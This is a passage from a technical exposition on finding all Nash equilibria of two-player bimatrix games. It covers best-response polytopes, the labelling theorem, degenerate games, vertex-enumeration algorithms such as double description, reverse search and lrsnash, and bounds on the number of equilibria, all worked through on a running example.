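Neither proof gives a way to compute the equilibrium. For three or more players, a purely linear method may also be impossible. Nash worked out a simplified three-player poker game by hand and found a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. A vertex of a polyhedron whose inequalities have whole-number coefficients has rational coordinates, so this irrational number cannot be a coordinate of one.

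Two-player games keep the linear structure. *Equilibrium Points in Bimatrix Games* (Vorob'ev, 1958) gave an algorithm that computes all equilibria of a bimatrix game, and Kuhn simplified it in 1961. Von Stengel credits Vorob'ev with the idea of listing the vertices of two polyhedra and checking which pairs are equilibria.

### The best-response polytopes

The obvious way to look for equilibria is to guess the supports and solve for probabilities that make the chosen strategies equally good, but one must then check that no other strategy does better. Suppose player 1 mixes rows 1 and 3 in the running game. Both rows must earn the same, so 3y₁ + 3y₂ = 6y₂, which gives y = (1/2, 1/2) and a payoff of 3 for each row. Row 2 earns 7/2 against this y, so the guess was wrong. The inequalities in the definition of an equilibrium already include this check.

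For player 2's strategies, these inequalities are Ay ≤ u in every row, together with y ≥ 0 and the condition that the entries of y add up to 1. The pairs (y, u) that satisfy them form a polyhedron, which in the running game is the region on or above a bent line. It is unbounded, because u can be arbitrarily large. Dividing by u, as in the short linear program for a matrix game, makes it bounded. With y′ = y/u, the inequalities Ay ≤ u become Ay′ ≤ 1, and the entries of y′ add up to 1/u. We can then drop the condition on the sum, because any nonzero y′ ≥ 0 determines u as 1 divided by the sum of its entries, and multiplying y′ by u gives back y.

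The same steps work for player 1's strategies, whose polyhedron contains player 2's payoffs: Bᵀx ≤ v in every column. Dividing by v and leaving out the primes, we get the two *best-response polytopes*

P = {x ≥ 0, Bᵀx ≤ 1} and Q = {y ≥ 0, Ay ≤ 1}.

In the running game, the bent line has corners at q = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with heights u = 3, 3, 4 and 6, where q is the probability of column 2. Dividing (1 − q, q) by these heights gives four of the vertices of Q: (1/3, 0), (2/9, 1/9), (1/12, 1/6) and (0, 1/6). The fifth vertex, (0, 0), is the limit of y/u as u grows without bound for a fixed y, and it doesn't correspond to any strategy.

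The division requires u and v to be positive. In matching pennies, A = (1 −1; −1 1), and against y = (1/2, 1/2) both rows earn 0. The inequalities y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1 and y₂ − y₁ ≤ 1 define a strip that is unbounded in the direction (1, 1) and contains no point for the equilibrium strategy. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs fixes this. Adding 1 to every entry of A raises player 1's expected payoff by 1 whatever the players do, so best replies stay the same. The table becomes (2 0; 0 2), and Q is now a square with side 1/2. The entries of its corner (1/2, 1/2) add up to 1, which gives y = (1/2, 1/2) and u = 1, or 0 after subtracting the constant.

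*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* requires only that A and Bᵀ have no negative entries and no column of zeros, since every strategy then leaves the opponent a reply with a positive payoff. The running game already meets this condition.

### The labelling theorem

Number the m rows 1, …, m and the n columns m + 1, …, m + n. In the running game, the rows have labels 1 to 3 and the columns have labels 4 and 5. A point x of P carries

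- label i of a row if xᵢ = 0, so that player 1 doesn't play the row;
- label m + j of a column if (Bᵀx)ⱼ = 1, so that the column is a best reply to x.

A point y of Q has row label i if (Ay)ᵢ = 1, and column label m + j if yⱼ = 0. Each label corresponds to one inequality of P and one of Q, and a point has the label if the corresponding inequality is tight at that point. A pair (x, y) is *completely labelled* if x and y together have all m + n labels.

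The theorem is that the equilibria of the game are exactly the completely labelled pairs other than (0, 0), once we scale x and y back to probabilities.

Every equilibrium gives a pair in which all labels appear. By the best-response condition, each pure strategy in an equilibrium either has probability 0 or is a best reply, and dividing x by v and y by u makes the best-reply payoffs equal to 1.

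For the other direction, take a completely labelled pair (x, y) other than (0, 0). Neither point can be 0. If y = 0, then Ay = 0 and y has no row labels, so x must have all of them and is also 0. The same argument applies if x = 0. So some xᵢ is positive, which means that x lacks label i. Then y must have it, so (Ay)ᵢ = 1. No entry of Ay exceeds 1, so 1 is the largest entry, and the rows whose labels y has are exactly the best replies to y. These include every row that player 1 plays, because x lacks the labels of those rows. By the best-response condition, x is a best reply to y, and exchanging the players shows that y is a best reply to x.

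The theorem holds for all bimatrix games, and for nondegenerate games it reduces the search for equilibria to a finite list of pairs of vertices. A game is *nondegenerate* if no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than the size of its support. If x has a support of size k, it carries m − k labels for unplayed rows and at most k for best replies, so at most m in total. Similarly, y carries at most n. Since a completely labelled pair needs all m + n labels, x must have exactly m, y exactly n, and no label can appear twice. In a nondegenerate game, m tight inequalities of P meet in a single point, so x is a vertex of P, and likewise y is a vertex of Q.

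### The three equilibria of the running game

The polytope P of the running game is three-dimensional. Besides x ≥ 0, it has the inequalities x₁ + 4x₃ ≤ 1 with label 4 and 2x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 1 with label 5. The polytope Q is a pentagon, with 3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 1, 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1 and 6y₂ ≤ 1 for labels 1, 2 and 3. Here are the vertices of Q, with the strategies they represent and player 1's best-reply payoff u.

| vertex of Q | labels | player 2's strategy | u |
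|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4, 5 | – | – |
| (1/3, 0) | 1, 5 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| (2/9, 1/9) | 1, 2 | (2/3, 1/3) | 3 |
| (1/12, 1/6) | 2, 3 | (1/3, 2/3) | 4 |
| (0, 1/6) | 3, 4 | (0, 1) | 6 |

For each vertex of P, we now write down the labels that it lacks and look for a vertex of Q that has them.

| vertex of P | labels | player 1's strategy | v | lacks | partner in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | – | – | 4, 5 | (0, 0) |
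| (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1, 5 | (1/3, 0) |
| (0, 1/2, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2, 4 | none |
| (0, 0, 1/4) | 1, 2, 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 3, 5 | none |
| (1, 1/2, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | 1, 2 | (2/9, 1/9) |
| (0, 1/8, 1/4) | 1, 4, 5 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 8/3 | 2, 3 | (1/12, 1/6) |

Leaving out the pair of origins, which also serves as the starting point of a path-following algorithm, the game has three equilibria:

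- x = (1, 0, 0), y = (1, 0), with payoffs 3 and 1;
- x = (2/3, 1/3, 0), y = (2/3, 1/3), with payoffs 3 and 2/3;
- x = (0, 1/3, 2/3), y = (1/3, 2/3), with payoffs 4 and 8/3.

Row 2 on its own fails because the missing labels 2 and 4 would require it to be a best reply to column 2, and row 3 is a better reply.

Both players prefer the third equilibrium to the other two, which cannot happen in a matrix game. Nash called a game *solvable* if its equilibria are *interchangeable*, meaning that a player's strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. Every matrix game has this property, but the running example doesn't. If player 1 takes row 1 from the first equilibrium and player 2 takes (1/3, 2/3) from the third, each would gain by switching.

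The three equilibria of this game also can't be exactly the solutions of a single linear program, because the solutions of a linear program form a convex set. The pair x = (5/6, 1/6, 0), y = (5/6, 1/6) lies halfway between the first two equilibria, but it isn't an equilibrium, since against this x, column 1 earns player 2 an expected 5/6 and column 2 only 1/3. Adding variables to the program wouldn't help, because a convex set stays convex when we ignore some of its coordinates.

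Larger games can have many more equilibria. If both players receive 1 when they choose the same number from 1 to n, and nothing otherwise, then P and Q are both n-dimensional unit cubes. Each vertex of P is paired with the vertex of Q that has the same coordinates equal to 1. Every pair except (0, 0) gives an equilibrium, so the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. For n = 5 there are 31, and Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2024) proved in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* that no nondegenerate 5 × 5 game has more.

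### Degenerate games

If we draw the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the game is nondegenerate with probability 1, but degenerate games also arise naturally. For example, if one of player 1's choices ends the game before player 2 moves, player 2's payoff is the same in every column of that row, so every column is a best reply to that row. The running game becomes degenerate if we change the 3 in the third row of B to a 4, which makes both columns best replies to row 3.

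The vertices (0, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1/8, 1/4) of P now merge into (0, 0, 1/4), which has labels 1, 2, 4 and 5 and lacks only label 3. Two vertices of Q, (1/12, 1/6) and (0, 1/6), have label 3, and so does every point of the edge between them. Row 3 is therefore in equilibrium with every strategy of player 2 from (1/3, 2/3) to (0, 1). The other two equilibria remain isolated. If the changed entry is slightly below 4, only an equilibrium near the (1/3, 2/3) end of this segment remains, and if it is slightly above 4, only the equilibrium at the (0, 1) end remains.

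A 2 × 2 game that von Stengel uses has two such sets, which intersect. Its payoff tables are A = (2 1; 1 1) and B = (1 1; 1 2), with labels 1 and 2 for the rows and 3 and 4 for the columns.

| vertex of P | labels | vertex of Q | labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | (0, 1) | 1, 2, 3 |
| (0, 1/2) | 1, 4 | (1/2, 0) | 1, 4 |

The vertex (1, 0) of P represents row 1 and is completely labelled together with either vertex of Q. The vertex (0, 1) of Q represents column 2 and is completely labelled together with either vertex of P. The only pair that is not completely labelled is (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), which lacks labels 2 and 3.

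So row 1 is in equilibrium with every strategy of player 2, and column 2 with every strategy of player 1. In the tables, player 2 earns 1 from either column against row 1, and row 1 is never worse for player 1 than row 2. The same holds for column 2 with the players exchanged. If we draw the strategy pairs as a square, with the probability of row 2 on one axis and the probability of column 1 on the other, the equilibria are two adjacent sides, forming an L that is connected but not convex.

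Each side of the L is a *maximal Nash subset*, which consists of a set S of strategies of player 1 and a set T of strategies of player 2 such that every member of S is in equilibrium with every member of T, and neither set can be enlarged. Nash had already introduced these sets in 1951 for any number of players, called them sub-solutions, and proved that S and T are closed and convex. In a bimatrix game, S and T are polytopes. To see why, let x and y be the points of P and Q that represent any given equilibrium. The points of P that have at least the labels of x form a face of P, and the points of Q that have at least the labels of y form a face of Q. Every point of the first face is completely labelled with every point of the second, so the product of the two faces consists of equilibria.

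The corners of these faces are vertices of P and Q, and a face consists of the weighted averages of its corners. A finite list therefore describes all equilibria of any bimatrix game, degenerate or not. One lists the completely labelled vertex pairs, apart from (0, 0), and then finds sets U of vertices of P and V of vertices of Q such that every vertex in U forms a listed pair with every vertex in V. The pairs of sets U and V that cannot be enlarged give the maximal Nash subsets, and the union of these subsets is the set of all equilibria. In the 2 × 2 example, one choice is U = {(1, 0)} with both vertices of Q, and the other is V = {(0, 1)} with both vertices of P. Mangasarian showed in 1964 that every equilibrium is a weighted average of equilibria at vertex pairs, and Winkels (1979) and Jansen (1981) gave the full description.

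### Equilibria as the solutions of a quadratic program

Labels turn the search for equilibria into a matching problem. It can also take the form of an optimisation problem, as Mangasarian and Stone showed in *Two-person nonzero-sum games and quadratic programming* (1964). Here x and y are ordinary mixed strategies again, and the problem is to

maximise xᵀ(A + B)y − u − v subject to Ay ≤ u in every row, Bᵀx ≤ v in every column, and x, y mixed strategies.

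The constraints are linear. The objective is minus the sum of the products xᵢ(u − (Ay)ᵢ) and yⱼ(v − (Bᵀx)ⱼ) from the equilibrium conditions. None of these products can be negative, so the objective is never positive, and it is 0 exactly when (x, y) is an equilibrium with payoffs u and v. At the third equilibrium of the running game, the two payoffs add up to 20/3, as do u = 4 and v = 8/3, so the objective is 0.

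This shows that the points with value 0 are the equilibria, but to conclude that the maximum is 0 we must also know that an equilibrium exists. Mangasarian and Stone took its existence from Nash's theorem, as Lahiri (2025) points out in *Equivalence Theorem for Simple Coordination Games*.

When u and v are as small as the constraints allow, the objective is the negative of the total that the two players could gain by each switching alone to a best reply. If a solver reaches such a point with value −1/6, the point isn't an equilibrium, and the players' possible gains total 1/6.

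In a matrix game, A + B = 0, so the product term vanishes and the objective is to maximise −u − v. No constraint contains both x and y, so the problem splits in two. One part minimises u over player 2's strategies, which finds the lowest ceiling on player 1's payoff. The other minimises v subject to −Aᵀx ≤ v. This constraint means that −v is at most the smallest entry of Aᵀx, so minimising v finds the highest floor. These are the dual pair of linear programs from von Neumann and Dantzig's time, and the minimum values of u and v sum to zero.

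Otherwise the product term usually destroys the convexity that makes linear programs easy. A maximisation problem is convex if its objective is concave, which means that the objective's value halfway between two points is at least the average of its values at those points. In the running game, the objective is 0 at the first two equilibria. Halfway between them, x = (5/6, 1/6, 0), y = (5/6, 1/6), u = 3 and v = 5/6. The product term is 11/3, and the objective is 11/3 − 3 − 5/6 = −1/6. This is below the average of 0, so the objective is not concave, and an algorithm that only moves in directions that increase it is not guaranteed to reach the maximum.

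The same thing happens in nearly every game. If we change x by s and y by t, the product term contributes sᵀ(A + B)t to the curvature, and reversing t reverses its sign. So if the objective bends downwards in one direction, it bends upwards in another. The only exceptions are games in which this term is 0 for every s and t, which requires each entry of A + B to be the sum of a number for its row and a number for its column. Then xᵀ(A + B)y is the sum of a linear function of x and a linear function of y. Lahiri calls these two-person additively-separable sum games, and linear programs find all their equilibria.

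The objective is linear in each player's variables separately, even when it is not linear overall. With y and u fixed, some vertex of player 1's polyhedron of pairs (x, v) therefore gives at least as high a value as any other point in it. With that vertex fixed, some vertex of player 2's polyhedron gives at least as high a value as (y, u). At an equilibrium the objective is already at its maximum of 0, so these two steps, starting from an equilibrium, end at one that is a pair of vertices. Mangasarian's algorithm of 1964 enumerates the vertices of the two unbounded polyhedra and keeps the pairs at which the objective is 0. The vertices of P and Q, which are bounded, are easier to list, and pairs of them can be checked by comparing labels instead of evaluating the objective.

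## Converting inequalities to vertices to find all equilibria (1953 onwards)

A game's payoff tables give only the inequalities of the polytopes P and Q. Comparing the labels of two vertices is easy, but finding the vertices is slow. For a 15 × 15 game, each polytope can have as many as 341,088 vertices. Allamigeon and colleagues name two methods as the state of the art. The older one adds the inequalities one at a time and updates the list of vertices after each. The newer one moves from vertex to vertex along the edges of the full polytope.

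### Adding one inequality at a time

Theodore Motzkin, Howard Raiffa, Gerald Thompson and Robert Thrall published the *double description method* in 1953, in a volume of papers on game theory. They wanted to compute the value and all the optimal strategies of a matrix game. The method starts with a few inequalities that define a polytope with obvious vertices. It then adds the other inequalities one at a time and works out the new vertices after each, so at every stage it describes the current polytope both by inequalities and by vertices.

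Suppose the method is finding the vertices of Q in the running game and has already processed y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and the inequalities for rows 1 and 2, which are 3y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 1 and 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≤ 1. These define a quadrilateral with vertices (0, 0), (1/3, 0), (2/9, 1/9) and (0, 1/5). The inequality for row 3 is 6y₂ ≤ 1. At the four vertices, 6y₂ equals 0, 0, 2/3 and 6/5, so the method keeps the first three and removes (0, 1/5). The line 6y₂ = 1 cuts the two edges that joined the removed vertex to its neighbours, creating a new vertex on each. On the edge from (0, 0), y₁ = 0, so the new vertex is (0, 1/6). On the edge from (2/9, 1/9), 2y₁ + 5y₂ = 1, and setting y₂ = 1/6 gives (1/12, 1/6). These two and the three that were kept are the five vertices of Q.

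The segment from (1/3, 0) to (0, 1/5) also crosses the line, at (1/18, 1/6), but it is a diagonal of the quadrilateral, and that point lies between the ends of the new side, so it is not a vertex. The method must therefore identify which pairs of vertices are neighbours. In a polygon, neighbours share a tight inequality. The corner (0, 1/5) has labels 2 and 4, so it shares a label with (0, 0) and with (2/9, 1/9) but not with (1/3, 0). In d dimensions, two vertices are neighbours if d − 1 independent inequalities are tight at both. Komei Fukuda and Alain Prodon revisited the method in 1996 and showed how to organise these tests well, which matters because there can be very many pairs.

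The order in which the method processes the inequalities can greatly affect how many vertices it has to list. Take the 20-dimensional cube, given by 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1, and add the inequality z₁ + … + z₂₀ ≤ 1/2. The resulting polytope has 21 vertices: the origin and the 20 points with one coordinate equal to 1/2 and the rest 0. If the new inequality comes last, the method first finds all 1,048,576 vertices of the cube and then discards all but the origin. If it comes right after the inequalities zᵢ ≥ 0, the list never grows beyond 21, and the inequalities zᵢ ≤ 1 change nothing.

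### Running the simplex method backwards

David Avis and Fukuda published *reverse search* in 1992. With a fixed rule for choosing edges, the simplex method moves from each vertex to exactly one successor, until it stops at the vertex where the linear function is best. The arrows from each vertex to its successor therefore form a tree in which every path leads to the best vertex. Reverse search starts at that vertex and explores the tree by following the arrows backwards.

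For example, on P in the running game, the function can be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which is smallest at the origin, and the rule can be to move to the neighbour with the smallest sum.

| vertex of P | labels | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | – |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1/2, 0) | 1, 3, 5 | 1/2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1/4) | 1, 2, 4 | 1/4 | (0, 0, 0) |
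| (0, 1/8, 1/4) | 1, 4, 5 | 3/8 | (0, 0, 1/4) |
| (1, 1/2, 0) | 3, 4, 5 | 3/2 | (0, 1/8, 1/4) |

The algorithm stores only the inequalities and the current vertex, and computes successors as needed instead of looking them up in this table. At the origin, it drops label 1 by increasing x₁ and reaches (1, 0, 0). The successor of (1, 0, 0) is the origin, so this edge belongs to the tree and the algorithm outputs the vertex. From there, dropping label 2 leads to (1, 1/2, 0), and dropping label 3 leads to (0, 0, 1/4). Each of these has a successor other than (1, 0, 0), so the algorithm skips both edges for now. Dropping label 4 leads back to the origin.

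After trying every label at (1, 0, 0), the algorithm applies the rule forwards and returns to the origin. Of the origin's labels, (1, 0, 0) lacks only 1, so the algorithm continues with label 2. This leads to (0, 1/2, 0), which has no new branches. Label 3 leads to (0, 0, 1/4), then (0, 1/8, 1/4) and then (1, 1/2, 0). The algorithm has now visited all six vertices. It keeps no record of the vertices it has visited, because each vertex has only one successor and so is found only once.

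### Memory, degenerate inputs and exact arithmetic

Double description keeps its whole current list of vertices in memory, since the next inequality could cut off any of them. Reverse search can write each vertex to a file and delete it from memory, and several processors can search different branches of its tree at the same time. When exactly d inequalities are tight at every vertex, where d is the dimension, the running time of reverse search is proportional to the number of vertices times a polynomial in d and the number of inequalities.

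Degenerate inputs are harder for reverse search, the method lrslib uses, which is why lrslib took so long on the cross-polytope. Reverse search identifies its position by a set of d tight inequalities, called a *basis*, and a degenerate vertex can have many bases. Degeneracy can also slow an algorithm from *On the Vertices of Delta-modular Polyhedra* (2025). For m inequalities in d dimensions, the algorithm takes on the order of d·m²·τ operations, where τ bounds the number of simple pieces into which the vertices' cones can be divided. A nondegenerate vertex contributes one piece, but a degenerate one often contributes several. Double description stores each vertex once, however many inequalities are tight there, so it often handles degenerate inputs better, provided that the intermediate polytopes stay small.

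Both methods repeatedly check whether an inequality is tight, which rounding makes difficult. At the vertex (2/9, 1/9) of Q, 3y₁ + 3y₂ is exactly 1, but a computer that rounds 2/9 and 1/9 may get a number slightly above or below 1. The program then can't determine for certain whether the vertex has label 1. Programs can avoid this by storing every number as a fraction of whole numbers, but this makes them considerably slower.

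Vertices can be found quickly with rounded arithmetic and then checked exactly with fractions. *Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026), a paper about dividing sets into parts of smaller diameter, needed the vertices of 154,626 polytopes in four and five dimensions, too many for double description with fractions. A fast program called Qhull listed candidate vertices using rounded numbers, and a second program recalculated each candidate exactly and checked that all its neighbours were also on the list. A list that passes this test contains every vertex. If a vertex w were missing, one could choose a linear function that is largest only at w and run the simplex method from a vertex on the list. Every step would lead to another vertex on the list, so the method would never reach w, which is impossible because the simplex method always reaches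 the optimum. When the check failed, for example at a degenerate vertex, the paper's program used cddlib, which does double description with fractions. Allamigeon and colleagues have built a formally verified check of a vertex list that can take less time than finding the vertices. It can also certify which vertices are neighbours.

### From vertices to equilibria

Until 2012 the website *Solve a Bimatrix Game* ran lrslib's reverse-search program lrs twice to list the vertices of both polytopes, and matched the two lists. Its maintainer, Rahul Savani, then switched to *lrsnash*, which Avis, Gabriel Rosenberg, Savani and von Stengel published in 2010 and which lists the vertices of only one polytope.

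Suppose lrsnash lists the vertices of P. For each vertex x, it takes the labels that x lacks, turns the corresponding inequalities of Q into equations, and looks for points of Q that satisfy them. In the running game, (1, 0, 0) lacks labels 1 and 5. The equations 3y₁ + 3y₂ = 1 and y₂ = 0 give y = (1/3, 0), which satisfies the other inequalities, so the two points give an equilibrium. The vertex (0, 1/2, 0) lacks labels 2 and 4, and the equations 2y₁ + 5y₂ = 1 and y₁ = 0 give (0, 1/5). The inequality for row 3 cut off this point in the double description step, so row 2 alone is not an equilibrium strategy. The vertex (0, 0, 1/4) lacks labels 3 and 5, and the equations 6y₂ = 1 and y₂ = 0 contradict each other.

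In a degenerate game, x may lack so few labels that a whole face of Q satisfies the equations, and lrsnash then lists the vertices of that face as well. In the degenerate variant of the running game, (0, 0, 1/4) lacks only label 3, so the face is an edge, and its two ends give the two extreme equilibria with row 3.

The choice of polytope matters because in a 4 × 100 game, for example, P has at most 5,252 vertices but Q can have 609,076. The manual for lrslib's *lrsnash* (2024) says that the order of the two payoff tables can change the running time significantly, and for large games it suggests running the program in both orders at once. The manual's example is the running game with the rows of A in reverse order. This leaves P unchanged, because P depends only on B, and swaps labels 1 and 3 on Q without changing its shape. Both games have three equilibria, but the strategies are paired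 differently. For example, (2/3, 1/3, 0) is paired with (1/3, 2/3) in the manual's game and with (2/3, 1/3) in the running game.

The other method in the 2010 paper is a modified version of EEE (*enumeration of extreme equilibria*). Charles Audet, Pierre Hansen, Brigitte Jaumard and Gilles Savard published the original in *Enumeration of All Extreme Equilibria of Bimatrix Games* (2001). The algorithm picks a pure strategy and tries both ways of satisfying the best-response condition (the strategy is unplayed or is a best reply), then repeats this with another strategy within each case. It uses linear programs to detect combinations of cases that have no solution, and abandons those branches.

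On the running game, such a search can go as follows.

- If column 1 is unplayed, player 2 plays only column 2, and player 1's best reply is row 3. But column 1 is then a better reply than column 2, so this branch is empty.
- If column 1 is a best reply and column 2 is unplayed, player 1's best reply is row 1. This is the first equilibrium.
- If both columns are best replies, then x₁ + 4x₃ = 2x₂ + 3x₃, which makes x₂ = 1/3. If row 1 is unplayed, x is (0, 1/3, 2/3), and rows 2 and 3 earn the same only against y = (1/3, 2/3). If row 3 is unplayed, x is (2/3, 1/3, 0), and y is (2/3, 1/3). If neither is unplayed, rows 1 and 3 must earn the same, so y is (1/2, 1/2), but then row 2 is better than both.

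The original EEE solved random games of up to 29 × 29 and up to 700 × 5. Fixing one dimension at five helps a great deal, because a five-dimensional polytope with 705 inequalities has at most 492,102 vertices. The number of extreme equilibria grew exponentially with the size of the game but stayed moderate in these tests. The 2010 version added exact integer arithmetic and handled degenerate games better. In a comparison with lrsnash, each method had strengths and weaknesses. EEE can discard many vertices at once by abandoning a branch, but it can also spend time on long branches that turn out to be empty. lrsnash visits every vertex of one polytope, even if the game has a single equilibrium.

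Some much larger games can be replaced by smaller ones. If A is the product of a 500 × 2 table and a 2 × 500 table, then the payoffs of all 500 rows depend on player 2's strategy only through two numbers. *Computing all Nash equilibria of low-rank bi-matrix games* (2025) uses this to construct the smaller game. On ten random 500 × 500 games in which both tables had this form, solving the reduced game took about 10 seconds on average on a desktop computer. The reduced game can have a different number of extreme equilibria. In one example, the original had 16 and the reduced game 12, although both had four maximal Nash subsets.

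Today's programs differ mainly in how they handle numbers and degenerate games. The standard lrsnash uses whole numbers of any length. A 64-bit version is three to four times faster and a 128-bit version about twice as fast, but both stop if a number becomes too large. Gambit, a collection of free programs for game theory, also lists all extreme equilibria of a two-player game. It first removes any strategy that is always worse than another, and repeats this for the strategies that remain, because no equilibrium uses the removed strategies. It can calculate with fractions or, faster, with rounded numbers, and since version 16.3.0 it can use lrsnash.

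*Handle degenerate games*, a page in the manual of the Python library Nashpy, gives an example of what such lists leave out. In a 3 × 3 matrix game in which rows 2 and 3 are identical, the library returns two equilibria. Player 1 plays row 1 half the time in both, and plays row 2 the other half in one and row 3 in the other. Dividing that other half between rows 2 and 3 in any proportion also gives an equilibrium, so the two that the library returns are the ends of a segment of equilibria.

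### How many equilibria a game can have

Listing all equilibria of a game takes at least as many steps as there are equilibria. In a nondegenerate game, each vertex of P belongs to at most one equilibrium, and the origin belongs to none, so the game has fewer equilibria than P has vertices. The *upper bound theorem*, which Peter McMullen proved in 1970, states that among polytopes of a given dimension with a given number of facets, the duals of *cyclic polytopes* have the most vertices.

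A cyclic polytope is the convex hull of N points on the curve (t, t², …, tᵈ). Its dual has N facets, and the vertices of the dual correspond to the facets of the cyclic polytope. To count these facets, consider the hyperplane through d of the N points. The curve meets this hyperplane at the roots of a polynomial of degree d, so the curve meets it only at the d chosen points and crosses it at each. The chosen points form a facet if all the other points lie on the same side, so the curve must cross an even number of times between any two of those other points. If we write 1 for each chosen point and 0 for each of the others, in order along the curve, the facets correspond to the strings in which every block of 1s between two 0s has even length. This is *Gale's evenness condition*. For five points in the plane, the strings are 11000, 01100, 00110, 00011 and 10001, which correspond to the five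 sides of a pentagon.

For a game with d rows and n columns, N = d + n, and the strings contain d 1s and n 0s. If d = 2ℓ, either the 1s form ℓ adjacent pairs placed among the 0s, or there is a single 1 at each end and ℓ − 1 pairs in between. The total is C(ℓ + n, ℓ) + C(ℓ + n − 1, ℓ − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. If d = 2ℓ + 1, there is a single 1 at one of the two ends, and the total is 2·C(ℓ + n, ℓ). For the running game, these formulas give 6 vertices for P and 5 for Q, which are the actual numbers.

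Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that a nondegenerate n × n game has at most 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. The game in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same strategy and 0 otherwise has exactly that many. Hans Keiding proved the conjecture for n up to 4, as did Andrew McLennan and In-Uck Park, and it also holds for n = 5. But in 1999 von Stengel found a 6 × 6 game with 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 2⁶ − 1 = 63.

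His construction uses dual cyclic polytopes for both P and Q. An equilibrium pairs a vertex of P with a vertex of Q that has exactly the labels the first vertex lacks, so the complement of the first vertex's string, with 0s and 1s exchanged, must represent a vertex of Q. If both polytopes have their labels in the same order, many complements violate Gale's condition. Von Stengel therefore exchanged the labels of Q in pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. In a 4 × 4 game, the string 01100110 has the complement 10011001, which the exchange turns into 01100110, and this satisfies the condition. The string 01111000 fails because its complement, 10000111, becomes 01001011, which contains isolated 1s. Of the 20 strings, 16 have complements that meet the condition after the exchange. One of these strings corresponds to the pair of origins, so the game has 15 equilibria. In larger games the construction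 gives more equilibria than the conjectured maximum.

| size of game | 2ⁿ − 1 | equilibria in von Stengel's construction | upper bound from vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 6 × 6 | 63 | 75 | 111 |
| 8 × 8 | 255 | 383 | 659 |
| 10 × 10 | 1,023 | 2,003 | 4,003 |

The number of equilibria in these games grows roughly like 2.414ⁿ, and the upper bound grows roughly like 2.6ⁿ. Adding one row and one column to the 6 × 6 game gives a 7 × 7 counterexample. Both players get a payoff of 1 where the new row and column meet, and 0 in the rest of that row and column. Each completely labelled pair of the 6 × 6 game then gives two in the 7 × 7 game, so 76 pairs become 152, and the 7 × 7 game has 151 equilibria, more than 2⁷ − 1 = 127.

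In November 2026 Ickstadt and colleagues extended the count to games that aren't square. One of their tools is a sign, +1 or −1, that Lloyd Shapley assigned to each equilibrium in 1974. If an edge of P joins two vertices that belong to equilibria, their signs are opposite. Signs cannot alternate around a triangle or a pentagon, so at least one corner doesn't belong to an equilibrium. In the running game, P has two triangular facets that don't touch. Each has at most two equilibrium vertices, which makes at most four in total, and one of these is the origin. So no game with this P can have more than three equilibria, the number in the running game.

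A 3 × n game can have 2n + 1 equilibria, the most that the vertices of P allow, for n = 3 and every n ≥ 5. To reach this number, every facet of P must have an even number of sides. This condition is also sufficient, because one can then colour the facets with three colours so that all three meet at every vertex, and the colours determine a suitable A. No suitable polytope with seven facets exists, and a 3 × 4 game has at most 7 equilibria, not the 9 that the vertices allow. For 4 × 5 games the vertices allow 26 equilibria, but Ickstadt and colleagues proved that the maximum is 17. They ruled out most polytopes with the sign argument, then had a computer try all 362,880 ways of matching the labels for each of the remaining 2,652 pairs of polytopes.

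In the swapped construction with a fixed, even number of rows, the share of vertices of P that belong to equilibria approaches 100% as the number of columns grows. A list of all equilibria of such a game is about as long as a list of all vertices of P, so in the worst case no method for finding all equilibria can do substantially better than lrsnash. However, the payoffs need very high precision to give a dual cyclic polytope, and Ickstadt and colleagues think that such games are unlikely to arise in practice.

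### Time measured against the output

Since the output can be exponentially long, a fair test of a method is whether it runs in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. Reverse search passes this test for nondegenerate polytopes, and efficient methods exist for some other classes, such as polytopes whose vertices have only 0 and 1 as coordinates, or polyhedra of fixed dimension. But all known general methods fail it in the worst case, as Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008) point out in *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard*. They proved that no method can pass it for unbounded polyhedra unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

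Their proof starts from a graph with a weight on each arrow. A *negative cycle* is a closed route along the arrows whose weights add up to less than 0. Each arrow from u to v with weight w gives the inequality x_v − x_u ≤ w. Adding the inequalities around a cycle cancels the left sides, so a negative cycle leads to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The negative cycles are exactly the smallest contradictory sets of these inequalities. By Farkas's lemma, every contradictory set has nonnegative multipliers that combine its inequalities into such a contradiction. If we scale the multipliers so that the right side is −1, they form a polyhedron whose vertices correspond one to one to the negative cycles. Any method for listing vertices would therefore also list negative cycles. Khachiyan and colleagues proved that, given some of the negative cycles of a graph, it is NP-complete to decide whether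 there are any others. An algorithm that listed them in time polynomial in the input and output could settle this. We would run it for as long as it could need if the given cycles were the only ones, and there are others exactly when it lists a new cycle or has not finished by then.

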